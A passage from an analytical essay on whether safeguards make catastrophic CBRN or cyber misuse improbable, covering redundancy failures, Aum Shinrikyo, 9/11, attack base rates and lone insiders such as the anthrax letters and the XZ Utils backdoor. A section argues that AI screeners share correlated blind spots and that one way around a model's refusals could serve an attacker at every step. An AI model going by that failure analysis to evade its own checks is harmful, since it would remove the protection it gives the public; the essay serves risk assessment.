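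Safeguards can fail together through a common-mode error, a fault that makes all the components fail. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) recounts Sagan's example of an aircraft with extra engines. Each additional engine lowers the chance that none is working but raises the chance that at least one catches fire and destroys the aircraft. Adding guards carries a similar risk, because any of them could be an insider who helps the attackers. If 1% of recruits would do so, a force of 20 has an 18% chance of including at least one. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry, though that share does not show whether larger forces suffer more thefts. Insiders can also turn a safeguard against its purpose, as a Germanwings co-pilot did in 2015 when he used a reinforced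 cockpit door to lock the captain out.

People also rely on each other, so a guard who knows that others are watching may watch less carefully. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, the design researcher Don Norman (2004) applies this to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, apparently caused by switches that engineers had installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews of the spacecraft, and Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the reason they missed the fault. We can't tell from one failure whether fewer reviewers would have caught it.

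The third problem is overconfidence. People who believe a system is safe take more risks with it or stop preparing for its failure. Fukushima is a national example. Yukiya Amano, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said a major contributing factor was the widespread assumption in Japan that such an accident was "simply unthinkable" (World Nuclear News, *Complacency contributed to Fukushima accident, says Amano*).

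Norman writes that when safety rules get in the way of the work, the most dedicated workers defeat them, for instance by propping open locked doors or writing down long passwords. Safeguards can also fail together for this reason, since the same deadline can lead one person to bypass several of them in one afternoon.

These mechanisms are plausible, but their strength determines whether extra guards help or harm. Bunn showed this by changing one assumption in Sagan's example of guards relying on each other. In Sagan's version, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried lowering it by 15% or 5% of its current value instead. The table gives the calculated chance that at least one guard performs under each assumption.

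| Guards | Minus 15 points each time | Reduced by 15% each time | Reduced by 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, the best force has two guards and a force of six is worthless, while under the mildest assumption a sixth guard does no harm. Bunn finds it hard to believe that six guards would be worthless, since experienced people around the world protect sites with far larger forces, but he concedes that no public data show which assumption is right. He also describes ways that more guards can improve security. Guards who expect attackers to outgun them may run, whereas a larger force may stand and fight. A larger force can also require two people for every critical task, and one traitor among 20 guards matters less than one among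 five.

Ghaffarzadegan later put Sagan's mechanisms into a computer simulation. Common-mode errors made security fall as the guard force grew, and reliance on others made this worse. Overconfidence did not cause a fall by itself, but it left the system more exposed to common-mode errors. The fall in security as guards were added follows largely from an assumption that managers hire more guards without getting better at supervising them. The result is therefore useful for describing how organisations can add safeguards badly, but it is weak evidence of how often they do. In a panel transcript from CISAC (2017), a security research centre at Stanford University, Sagan recalled that his exchange with Bunn was rather theoretical and made them both realise how little good empirical work on insiders existed.

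### Normal accidents and high reliability

Sagan's argument extends normal-accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow argued that serious accidents will eventually happen in any system that has both interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways that neither designers nor operators foresee, and tight coupling, where there is little time or slack between a failure and its consequences. On this theory, redundancy can contribute to accidents, because every back-up adds interactions and makes the system harder to understand.

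Perrow's evidence is mostly detailed studies of accidents. A central one covers the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open while a control-room indicator led the operators to believe it had closed.

A group of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, started from the opposite observation, that some organisations run dangerous and tightly coupled operations for years with remarkably few serious accidents. They studied work on the flight decks of US Navy aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at a nuclear power plant. Redundancy seemed to work in these organisations, and the group credited their good records to constant training, people who check one another's work, and a readiness to let whoever knows most about a problem make the decision, whatever their rank.

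Both sides chose their cases by outcome, so we cannot tell from Perrow's accidents how many similar systems ran safely, or from the Berkeley group's successes how many organisations with the same habits later failed. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, because another safe year does not rule out an eventual accident. Sagan attempted a fairer comparison in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear weapons during the Cold War. No weapon had exploded accidentally, which seemed to favour the high-reliability researchers, but he found a series of close calls in the records, some involving the safeguards themselves, and judged that Perrow's theory explained them better.

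The organisations in the Berkeley studies practised every day, which matters more for safeguards against catastrophic misuse. A carrier's crew lands aircraft constantly and learns from small mistakes. A customs officer or laboratory guard may never meet someone planning mass murder, and Bunn lists complacency about events that "virtually never occur" among the main difficulties of security work. He recommends tests in which mock attackers try to get in. Such tests could give safeguards against rare events some of the practice that carrier crews get from their work, which gives some support to the conditional form of the claim. The strong form needs evidence that existing safeguards already perform this well.

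### Two meanings of complexity

People who consider catastrophic misuse improbable often cite complexity, which can either lower or raise the risk. A complex plan, such as one that must overcome Mueller's 20 obstacles, is harder for an attacker to carry out. But when the society under attack is both complex and tightly coupled, one failure can spread to places that seem unconnected.

The CrowdStrike outage disrupted so much because many organisations running critical services had bought the same product. The faulty file was available for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Yet it grounded flights, took broadcasters off air and cut off access to health care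 and banking, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

Friction supports the claim because it lowers the odds that an attack succeeds. The general complexity of modern society is not good evidence for the claim, since it could just as well raise the toll of a successful attack. Friction protects best when an attacker has only one chance and must do everything in order. Each obstacle matters less when a group can repeat a failed task or take months to correct its mistakes.

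A single target can also present few practical obstacles and be tightly connected to many other systems. Someone who corrupts a widely used piece of software can reach thousands of companies by breaking into one, bypassing each victim's separate defences. Biological or chemical attackers have no similar way around most physical obstacles.

Loose coupling, by contrast, makes systems more resilient. Hospitals that buy from different suppliers, or that can work on paper for a day, stop a failure from spreading even if they can't prevent it. Resilience also depends on recovery. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again by July 29, ten days after the faulty update.

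### AI as a shared cause

A single AI assistant could both help an attacker and weaken several safeguards at once. It may help with several steps of an attack, and small improvements across many steps compound. It can also replace several people whose suspicion used to work as separate safeguards. An attacker who had to question a chemist, an engineer and a doctor risked alarming each of them. If all the questions go to one AI model, a single way around its refusals may work for all of them.

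Relying on one assistant also has drawbacks for the attacker. The company that runs the model can see the questions together, whereas each expert would have seen only part of the plan. This drawback disappears if the attacker runs an openly available model on their own computer. An error built into the model may also spoil more than one step.

Many institutions that guard against misuse may come to rely on a few similar models. If DNA suppliers, banks and AI companies all screen for danger with models that overlook the same things, their checks will provide less protection than the same number of independent checks would. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how similar the mistakes of different models are, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions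 on another.

On the first leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% of the time. On the second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. The more accurate two models were, the more similar their mistakes tended to be, even when different companies had built them on different designs. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues, working at the same time with another measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

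The 60% figure cannot serve as β because it measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, while β depends on how often both are wrong at the same time. Two screeners that can only allow or refuse a request always agree when both are wrong, however rarely that happens. The questions also tested general knowledge, and nobody was trying to deceive the models. The study is good evidence that different models share blind spots, but it doesn't measure how often several of them would miss the same attack.

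A second experiment more closely resembles a chain of safeguards. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen independently, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would have received no interview. When each firm used a model picked at random, about 20% received none. Not all of this gap is error, because good judges should reject the same unsuitable applicants. But it shows that when many institutions consult similar models, multiplying their individual rejection rates can greatly underestimate how often they all reject the same applicant.

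In the same study, models also graded other models' answers. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. An AI company that uses one model to check whether another has handled a dangerous request properly could face the same problem.

Buying models from different companies would only partly prevent them from making the same mistakes. After allowing for accuracy and other characteristics, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by only about two percentage points on one leaderboard and seven on the other. Most of the agreement remained when the developers differed. A different kind of check, such as locked storage or an employee who phones the customer, would probably catch more of what an AI screener misses than a second model would.

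## Why most attempts at mass killing have failed

The third premise is that most past attempts at mass killing failed or killed far fewer people than the attackers intended. No terrorist group is known to have killed 50 people in a single attack with a CBRN weapon. The reasons for these failures matter as much as the record, because AI may weaken some of those reasons and leave others unchanged.

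### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-documented attempt was by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway on March 20, 1995. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reconstructs the cult's weapons programmes using interviews with its leading members, some of them on death row. Philipp Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* summarises the team's findings on the biological weapons. Japanese investigators had taken less interest in these because, unlike the chemical weapons, they had caused no casualties.

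Few terrorist groups have had resources comparable to Aum Shinrikyo's. Shoko Asahara founded Aum as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s, and by 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties there, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at the US Military Academy, puts the cult's total following in the tens of thousands and its donations at hundreds of millions of dollars. The cult recruited scientists and spent millions on its weapons programmes. About a dozen leaders carried out the attacks themselves, while many members who worked at the production sites probably did not know what they were making.

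Asahara had predicted an apocalypse since 1985. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on Japan's parliamentary election and won very few votes. That defeat apparently persuaded him to bring the apocalypse about.

Aum began with a bacterial toxin. Danzig's team estimates that the cult made about 450 tonnes of liquid, which had no effect on the mice it was tested on. One member fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. The cult still sprayed the liquid near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice the attacks.

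In 1992 the cult turned to anthrax. The following year it released tonnes of material from the roof of a building in a residential district, and later from a truck. Neighbours complained about the smell, and some birds and pets died, though perhaps from another cause. No one seems to have been harmed, not even the members who inhaled the material. Aum probably never obtained a dangerous strain of either organism.

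The cult did kill people with a chemical weapon, sarin, which it released in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and in Tokyo the next year. The two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The World's *30 years since Japan’s worst domestic terrorist attack* (2025) gives a later count of 14 deaths and nearly 6,000 injuries for Tokyo alone. After five years of work, the cult had not come close to killing 50 people in either attack, although the Tokyo attack could well have met California's threshold, which also counts serious injuries.

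### What stopped Aum from killing more

Technical difficulty is enough to explain why the biological attacks failed. Bleek thinks that if the cult had obtained a dangerous strain, it would probably have struggled to grow it. Even if it had succeeded, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to it, and its crude methods of release would have reached few other people. The head of the biological programme had trained on viruses and lacked tacit knowledge of bacteria, which is skill that comes from practice and is hard to pass on in writing. Danzig said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas people with the right training are familiar with the work on chemical weapons.

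The cult's internal dysfunction made these difficulties worse. Leaders exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, and the cult moved to mass production without evidence that it had a harmful organism. It also spent time on earthquake machines and space mirrors. Bleek attributes the failure as much to bungling as to the inherent difficulty of the task. This weakens the case as evidence for the claim, since a better-run group would make fewer of these mistakes.

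The authorities had several warnings. After the neighbours' complaints in 1993, the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. In April 1994, lawyers opposed to the cult told a regional police force that Asahara had been preaching about sarin, and the cult attacked Matsumoto that June. The police planned to search Aum's buildings on March 22, 1995, but the subway attack came two days earlier. In The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025), the official who oversaw the investigation says he feels responsible for the "indecision" that preceded the attack.

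Police disrupted Aum Shinrikyo's chemical and biological weapons programmes without meaning to. In the autumn of 1990 they arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that it was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Aum expected a raid, dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, and did not revive the biological work until 1992. Danzig's team describes the police's pursuit of the cult as "remarkably lax", but found that occasional police actions led Aum to shelve its programmes several times. They also report that Aum, fearing discovery, discarded its purer sarin months before the Tokyo attack, which made the attack less deadly. The same fear may have hastened the attack, because the leaders had learned that raids were coming and apparently hoped to strike first.

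Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed mainly because of technical difficulty and bad management, while police action probably reduced deaths in Tokyo. But some of the technical difficulty came from an institutional check. Aum chose not to order its organisms from legitimate collections, presumably because investigators could have traced the purchase, and the organisms it got elsewhere were probably useless. The collections' records protected the public even though nobody there suspected the cult.

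Critics of the claim can point out that failure did not discourage Aum, and that the lack of consequences for its early crimes emboldened it. Bleek suggests treating failed attacks as possible signs of more successful ones to come. Danzig compares the threat from cults to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but one is loaded.

### Weapons programmes run by states

Governments have had more money than Aum and no police to fear, but many of their biological weapons programmes disappointed them too. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, an article in *International Security*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that success depends on intangible factors such as how a programme organises its work, who manages it, and what its social environment is like. She finds that these factors held back South Africa's and Aum's programmes just as they did larger programmes. Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) develops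 the argument in a book of the same name and concludes that developing such weapons is slow and expensive and rarely brings the expected results, however much a government spends.

Tacit knowledge helps to explain why most attempts at mass killing have failed. People pick it up by working alongside someone who already has it and by discussing what went wrong. A secret programme has to restrict who talks to whom, which slows its members' learning. A small group that tries to stay undetected will therefore find it harder to acquire the necessary skill.

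"Expected results" is a demanding standard, however. Governments wanted weapons that would keep in storage and work reliably in a war, and a programme can fall short of that and still be catastrophic by other standards. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, enough to pass the lowest of the three thresholds. The Soviet programme was far larger than anything a terrorist group could build, so the accident does not show that a small group could do the same.

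Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence also comes from a time when people acquired tacit knowledge from one another, so experiments are needed to test whether AI can supply it.

### How few people try

Most people who are willing to kill for a cause do not want to kill as many people as possible. The terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins argued in the 1970s that terrorists wanted a large audience rather than a high death toll, since a massacre can drive away a movement's supporters and provoke governments to destroy it. Religious and apocalyptic groups such as Aum, which had no supporters to lose among people it expected to die anyway, have since made that generalisation less reliable.

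People who want to kill many others mostly choose guns and explosives, which are familiar and reliable. One database lists 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2007. Bleek knows of only two non-state efforts to make and spread an aerosolised biological weapon or anthrax: Aum's and the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. The difference is very large, although the two counts measure different things and secret efforts may have gone unnoticed.

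Attacks with conventional weapons can also pass the first two thresholds. On October 7, 2023, gunmen led by Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel. A group that can do this has little reason to spend years on a weapon that may not work, though few groups have the fighters, arms or territory that Hamas had.

Lack of interest in mass killing protects society well, but that interest can grow quickly. Aum went from a peaceful yoga school to attempted mass murder in about six years. When very few people want mass death, a single new group can also increase their number by a large proportion.

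### Al Qaeda and the attacks of September 11

Al Qaeda had a motive for mass killing, which most terrorist groups lack. According to the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, al Qaeda agents in the 1990s apparently paid for what they believed was uranium, but found that it was fake. The report also describes a Malaysian recruit who spent several months in 2001 trying to grow anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar, Afghanistan. Al Qaeda lost its Afghan base in the American-led invasion that autumn, and the Malaysian authorities arrested the recruit in December.

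Analysts disagree about how close al Qaeda came to succeeding. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who had led the US government's work to find out whether the group had weapons of mass destruction, gives a timeline of its efforts in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010). He argues that its leaders passed over cruder weapons because they were holding out for ones that could kill on a large scale. CTC Sentinel is more sceptical, and points out that Aum had scientists and ample money but still killed relatively few people. The two views are compatible, because al Qaeda could have been determined and still a long way from success. Its Afghan laboratory closed too early to show what it could have achieved with more time.

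The attacks of September 11, 2001 are the main counter-example to the premise. Nineteen al Qaeda hijackers killed 2,977 people with four airliners, in a plot that the 9/11 Commission estimated cost between $400,000 and $500,000. They had to enter the country, train as pilots, pass airport security and take control of the aircraft, all without anyone giving them away. But because they used the aircraft as weapons, they avoided the production work that had defeated Aum's biologists. The plot also had some redundancy, because the failure of one team did not stop the other three.

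Institutions missed several chances to stop the September 11 hijackers. By March 2000 the CIA had information that one future hijacker held a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but nobody put the two men on a watchlist until late August 2001. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that followers of Osama bin Laden might be training at American flight schools. A month later, agents in Minneapolis were holding a suspicious flight student, Zacarias Moussaoui, but could not persuade headquarters to seek a warrant to search his belongings. On the day of the attacks, the airlines' computer system selected several hijackers for extra screening, but the rules at the time applied it only to their checked luggage.

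Several of these failures happened because agencies did not share what they knew, so nobody could see that the clues were connected. Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were, since investigators had to pick them out from many others that led nowhere. The plot's success shows that a large and complicated plot can succeed even when parts of the government have already noticed some of the people in it, but it does not show that most such plots succeed.

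### What an absence of attacks proves

No small group has ever killed more than 100,000 people. If such an attack has the same chance *r* every year, the chance of 50 years without one is (1 − *r*)^50, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 5.8%. Statisticians approximate this limit with the rule of three. If an event has not happened in *n* years, the highest annual rate that the record cannot exclude at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n*, so 50 years without an attack cannot rule out an annual rate of about 6%.

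A rate of 6% a year would mean a 46% chance of at least one attack in a decade, which is not improbable. The 6% figure is an upper bound, so the true rate could be far lower, but the absence of attacks alone cannot show that it is. Lowering the bound to 1% a year would take about 300 years without an attack, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000.

Counting attempts instead of years does not help much, because there have been so few attempts. Bunn counted at most six attempts to acquire nuclear material, and none led to a bomb. Six failures rule out only a success rate above 39% per attempt, at 95% confidence.

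The rule also assumes that conditions stay the same. If capable AI changes what attackers can do, only the years since it became available count directly, and three years without a catastrophic attack rule out only annual rates above 63%, a limit too high to be useful.

Defenders of the claim have a better argument from the record. If attacks that kill 100,000 people were at all likely, there should have been many smaller attacks with the same kinds of weapon, killing hundreds or thousands, but those have not happened either. Allison was also not alone in predicting an attack that did not come. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after the Tokyo attack, several senior public figures and political scientists expected terrorists to cause mass casualties with a CBRN weapon within five or ten years.

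### Why the size of attacks matters

Researchers can also use the frequency of smaller attacks to estimate the chance of larger ones with any weapon. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2013), Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard fitted curves to how often attacks of different sizes occurred in the database of 13,274 deadly attacks. From these curves, they estimated that the chance of at least one attack as large as those of September 11 between 1968 and 2007 had been between 11% and 35%. If the rate had been constant, that would be about 3% to 10% per decade.

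On this estimate, the 2001 attacks were consistent with the normal pattern of terrorism. The result depends on severity having a heavy tail, which means that very large attacks, though rare, are much more common than the size of a typical attack would suggest. City populations also have a heavy tail, while human height has a thin one, so nobody is ten times taller than average.

The table compares two invented curves that match for smaller attacks. In both, 100 attacks kill at least 50 people, and 38 of those kill at least 100. The heavy-tailed curve is a power law, in which the number of attacks falls by a factor of about 25 each time the minimum death toll grows tenfold. On the thin-tailed curve, the number falls by 62% each time the minimum rises by 50 deaths.

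| Deaths in one attack | Attacks with a heavy tail | Attacks with a thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 | 100 | 100 |
| At least 100 | 38 | 38 |
| At least 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.000001 |
| At least 100,000 | 0.002 | Practically none |

The curves differ by a factor of more than a million at 1,000 deaths, but an analyst who had seen only attacks with fewer than 100 deaths could not easily tell them apart. Under the heavy-tailed curve, the 1.5% of attacks that kill at least 1,000 people would on average account for about 30% of deaths. A long run of smaller attacks is therefore poor evidence that the next one will be small.

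A published *Discussion* (2014) of Clauset and Woodard's paper objects to predicting rare events from history alone, and notes that the paper describes the limits of its data and models in detail. In their *Rejoinder* (2014), Clauset and Woodard point out that the sizes of attacks worldwide follow a surprisingly smooth pattern, although each attack depends on chance and local circumstances. They take this as a sign that the frequency of large attacks can be estimated accurately from the frequency of much smaller ones.

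Their argument is convincing for attacks about as deadly as those of September 11, 2001, because the data extend that far. It is much weaker for attacks that kill 100,000 people. Nearly all the attacks in such databases involve guns, bombs or similar weapons, and data on bombings can't show how often someone might start an epidemic. The curve could drop sharply above a few thousand deaths because conventional weapons can't kill more people than that, or a different kind of weapon could follow a different curve.

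### Difficulty, lack of interest and institutional checks

CBRN weapons have rarely killed thousands of people, probably mostly for lack of interest, since almost nobody has tried to use them that way. Most of those who tried and failed did so because the task was difficult, at least with biological weapons. It is harder to judge how much institutional checks contributed. They were slow and partly accidental in Aum's case, and they failed before September 11. But attacks went ahead in both cases, and historians know much less about plots that an early arrest or an informer ended before anyone could tell how far they would have gone. Al Qaeda's laboratory, which took a war to close, is a partial exception.

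The three explanations also overlap. Institutional checks create some of the difficulty, because governments guard nuclear material and Aum avoided suppliers that might have identified it. Difficulty also makes groups less interested in trying. After his biological attacks failed, Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time. The al Qaeda memo that Mueller cites, which told members to use what was available, reflects a similar judgement.

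If AI made these weapons easier to produce, it could therefore improve the odds of the few who already try, and it might also lead some groups that now choose guns because nothing else works to reconsider. It would not give most people, or even most terrorists, a reason to want mass death, so the protection that comes from this lack of motive should largely remain. Checks on physical materials would remain too, as long as an attacker still needed the materials.

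The record is good evidence that catastrophic CBRN attacks were improbable in the decades before capable AI. It is weaker evidence that institutional checks were the main reason. The difficulty of carrying out such attacks also protected people, and that is the protection AI is most likely to weaken.

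## People who got past the safeguards alone

Someone who acts alone has no accomplices who might talk, and may not need the resources that Aum Shinrikyo spent years assembling. Five cases show how one person, or one central figure, got past safeguards that others relied on. They are the anthrax letters of 2001, Anders Breivik's attacks in Norway in 2011, the crash of Germanwings flight 9525 in 2015, the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, and a backdoor that someone hid in the XZ Utils software in 2024. AI played no known part in any of them, but they are useful for assessing the claim because they show which safeguards existed, why they failed, who noticed, and what limited the harm.

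### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and to news organisations in New York and Florida. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. After a seven-year investigation, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) named as the sole culprit Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to seek charges, so no court tested the evidence.

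That evidence was partly genetic and partly circumstantial. The FBI traced the spores to a flask that Ivins kept, and he could not explain why he had worked alone in the laboratory late at night shortly before each mailing. The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the science at the FBI's request. It found the genetic results consistent with the spores having come from the flask, but less conclusive than the Department of Justice had stated, because similar mutations might have arisen separately in another batch. The council concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from, and it took no position on anyone's guilt.

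Later reviews added to these doubts. According to PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*, an FBI team recommended experiments in 2007 to check whether the mutations were unique to the flask, but nobody carried them out. In *Anthrax* (2014), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the FBI for giving no measure of uncertainty with its results. It too took no position on the FBI's conclusion.

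The anthrax letters are still evidence about insiders even if Ivins was innocent. Researchers isolated the strain in Texas in 1981, laboratories had kept it ever since, and nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of it. Whoever sent the letters therefore almost certainly got the anthrax from a laboratory, directly or through someone else. The conclusion that one person did everything is less certain because it depends on the case against Ivins.

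Fort Detrick's safeguards were largely not enforced. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained two security reviews from 2002, which found that any researcher, aide or temporary worker could have taken anthrax out of the laboratory. New employees handled dangerous germs before their background checks were complete. The personnel database omitted 213 employees and still listed 80 people who had left. An Army regulation on hazardous biological materials had been in force for 22 years, but staff at two of the site's three laboratories did not know about it, and staff at the third ignored it as outdated.

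The vetting of Ivins also failed. CBS News' *Panel: Anthrax vetting should have been tougher* reports that a court-ordered panel concluded his psychiatric history would have disqualified him from a secret-level clearance, and so from access to anthrax, if investigators had known about it. Ivins had left much of that history off his medical forms. But he had named a psychiatrist he saw before the laboratory hired him in 1980, and the investigators never interviewed her or read her records. According to NTI, a nuclear-security organisation, he also put question marks beside items about depression and multiple personality disorder, and nobody asked him why.

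The panel's findings are better evidence about the vetting than about who sent the letters. The Hospitalist, a medical publication, warned that some readers would take Ivins's disturbing behaviour as proof of guilt, and questioned whether psychiatrists should play such a role in a criminal investigation.

A doctor uncovered the attack after others had mistaken the first victims' skin infections for spider bites and other harmless conditions. *Public Health in the Time of Bioterrorism* (Perkins, Popovic and Yeskey, 2002) credits Larry Bush, an infectious-disease specialist in Florida, with recognising the first case of inhaled anthrax in the United States in more than 25 years. Health officials confirmed the case on October 4, 16 days after the postmark on the first letters.

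About 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution after the 2001 anthrax letters. When a Senate employee opened one of the letters on October 15, everyone in the immediate area promptly received preventive treatment (Hsu, Lukacs and colleagues, 2002, *The Public Health Response and Epidemiologic Investigation*). But the Washington mail centre that had handled the letters stayed open until October 21, and one of its workers died that day and another the next.

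The sender may not have wanted to kill as many people as possible. He or she told the senators that their letters contained anthrax, and told the earlier recipients to take penicillin. Anthrax also does not normally spread from person to person. Public health measures probably saved lives, but the low death toll does not show that they would have kept deaths low if the attacker had wanted to kill more people.

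### Anders Breivik

On July 22, 2011, Anders Behring Breivik, a far-right extremist, set off a car bomb outside government buildings in Oslo, killing eight people. He then went to a political youth camp on the island of Utøya and shot dead 69 more. According to The Local, a news site, an independent commission concluded in 2012 that the authorities could have prevented the bombing by carrying out security measures they had already adopted, and that the police could realistically have acted faster on Utøya.

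Officials had expected an attack much like the bombing. Threat assessments and exercises had featured a car bomb at the government complex for many years, the 22 July Commission noted in its English summary. In 2010 the authorities approved a plan to close the street in front of the main building. A year later the barriers were unfinished, there were no temporary obstacles, and nobody strictly enforced the parking ban, according to Associated Press details relayed by KALW radio (2012). The commission blamed the ministries for an "abrogation of responsibility" over the closure, The Christian Science Monitor (2012) reported.

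The police then missed a chance to catch Breivik between the two attacks. Ten minutes after the explosion, a member of the public told them about a man in police uniform who was holding a pistol and behaving strangely, and gave them his van's number plate. The call-taker recognised that the tip was important and took it to the operations centre. It sat there for 20 minutes before someone passed it on, and then nobody read it for another two hours, according to PRI's *Norway shooting report* (2012). By then Breivik was on the island. Faulty communications and an overloaded boat that broke down delayed the police further, and he went on shooting for more than an hour before they arrested him.

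It is less clear whether anyone could have stopped Breivik earlier. The commission thought that the security service could have become aware of him before July 22 "with better ways of working and a broader focus" (quoted by the World Socialist Web Site, 2012, a sharp critic of the Norwegian authorities). But the commission qualified this finding, and knowing about someone falls well short of having grounds to arrest him. If the street had been closed, Breivik might also have parked elsewhere or started with the island, which was much less protected and where nine in ten of the deaths occurred.

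### Germanwings flight 9525

On March 24, 2015, the co-pilot Andreas Lubitz locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Regulators had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so that nobody could open a locked door from outside. The door worked as designed, but because the attacker was already in the cockpit, it kept the captain from stopping him.

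Medical checks were meant to keep unfit pilots out of the cockpit. Lubitz had suffered a severe depressive episode in 2008 and 2009, and his medical certificate carried a waiver that would lapse if the depression returned, according to Fortune (2016). RNZ (2016) reported that a doctor urged him to enter a psychiatric hospital weeks before the crash, but nobody alerted his employer. His family and colleagues did not tell the airline either, according to AVweb's *Germanwings Report*. German doctors could break confidentiality to protect the public, but the French investigators found that the rules did not make clear how great the danger had to be.

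The investigators did not recommend changing the door. Euronews (2016) reported that they considered it impossible to design one that would stop threats from both inside and outside the cockpit. They also did not recommend requiring a second person in the cockpit, although many European airlines had adopted that rule. Judging the door by this crash alone would be a mistake, because nobody can count the hijackings it has deterred. The September 11 hijackers killed almost 20 times as many people as Lubitz, so a door that prevents one such attack could be worth having even if it makes a crash like his easier.

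Nothing on board limited the harm once Lubitz locked the cockpit door. The death toll depended on how many people the aircraft carried and where it crashed.

### A. Q. Khan

Khan led work on Pakistan's nuclear weapons and became a national hero. The network he had built to buy technology for Pakistan later exported it. For almost two decades, the network supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya with nuclear technology, expertise and designs, evading national and international export controls, according to the Rising Powers Initiative, an academic programme. In a thesis summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, Christopher Clary judged this the most severe loss of control over nuclear technology ever.

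The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, identified about 40 associates of Khan, only a few of whom were in prison when its study appeared, Agence France-Presse reported. But his network depended on the freedom that Pakistan gave him. NTI found that he had little or no government oversight, and reported that an aide close to Pakistan's president said Khan "had a complete blank check".

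Analysts disagree about how far Khan acted against the Pakistani state's wishes. The Institute for Science and International Security concluded that his network was essentially criminal and that the government did not direct it, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The IISS described Khan as sometimes an official and sometimes an independent businessman, and thought the government should have known what he was doing, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. If some officials approved or ignored what he was doing, this was partly a case of a state declining to apply its own safeguards.

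Libya, one of Khan's customers, finally exposed much of the network. American agents had intercepted a ship carrying parts to Libya, and when the country gave up its weapons programmes, it released so much information that Pakistan had to investigate, according to the Arms Control Association. The network caused no known deaths directly, so it falls below all three thresholds. But counting deaths understates its importance, because it may have raised the chance of a nuclear war that would pass all of them.

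### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free file-compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. In late February and early March 2024, its official releases contained a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer, which threatened the standard method administrators use to log in to servers remotely. The main safeguard for such software is that anyone can read the code and object, but inspecting the project's public code would have revealed nothing wrong, according to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024).

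Andres Freund, a software engineer, found the backdoor by accident. Over several weeks he had noticed that logins on some of his machines were slow and used too much processing power, so he investigated. He announced the backdoor on a security mailing list on March 29, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). The affected systems were mostly very new versions of Linux or ones that update continuously, according to Linux Compatible, a news site. Most organisations run older, more stable versions, so their delay in adopting new software gave Freund time to find the backdoor.

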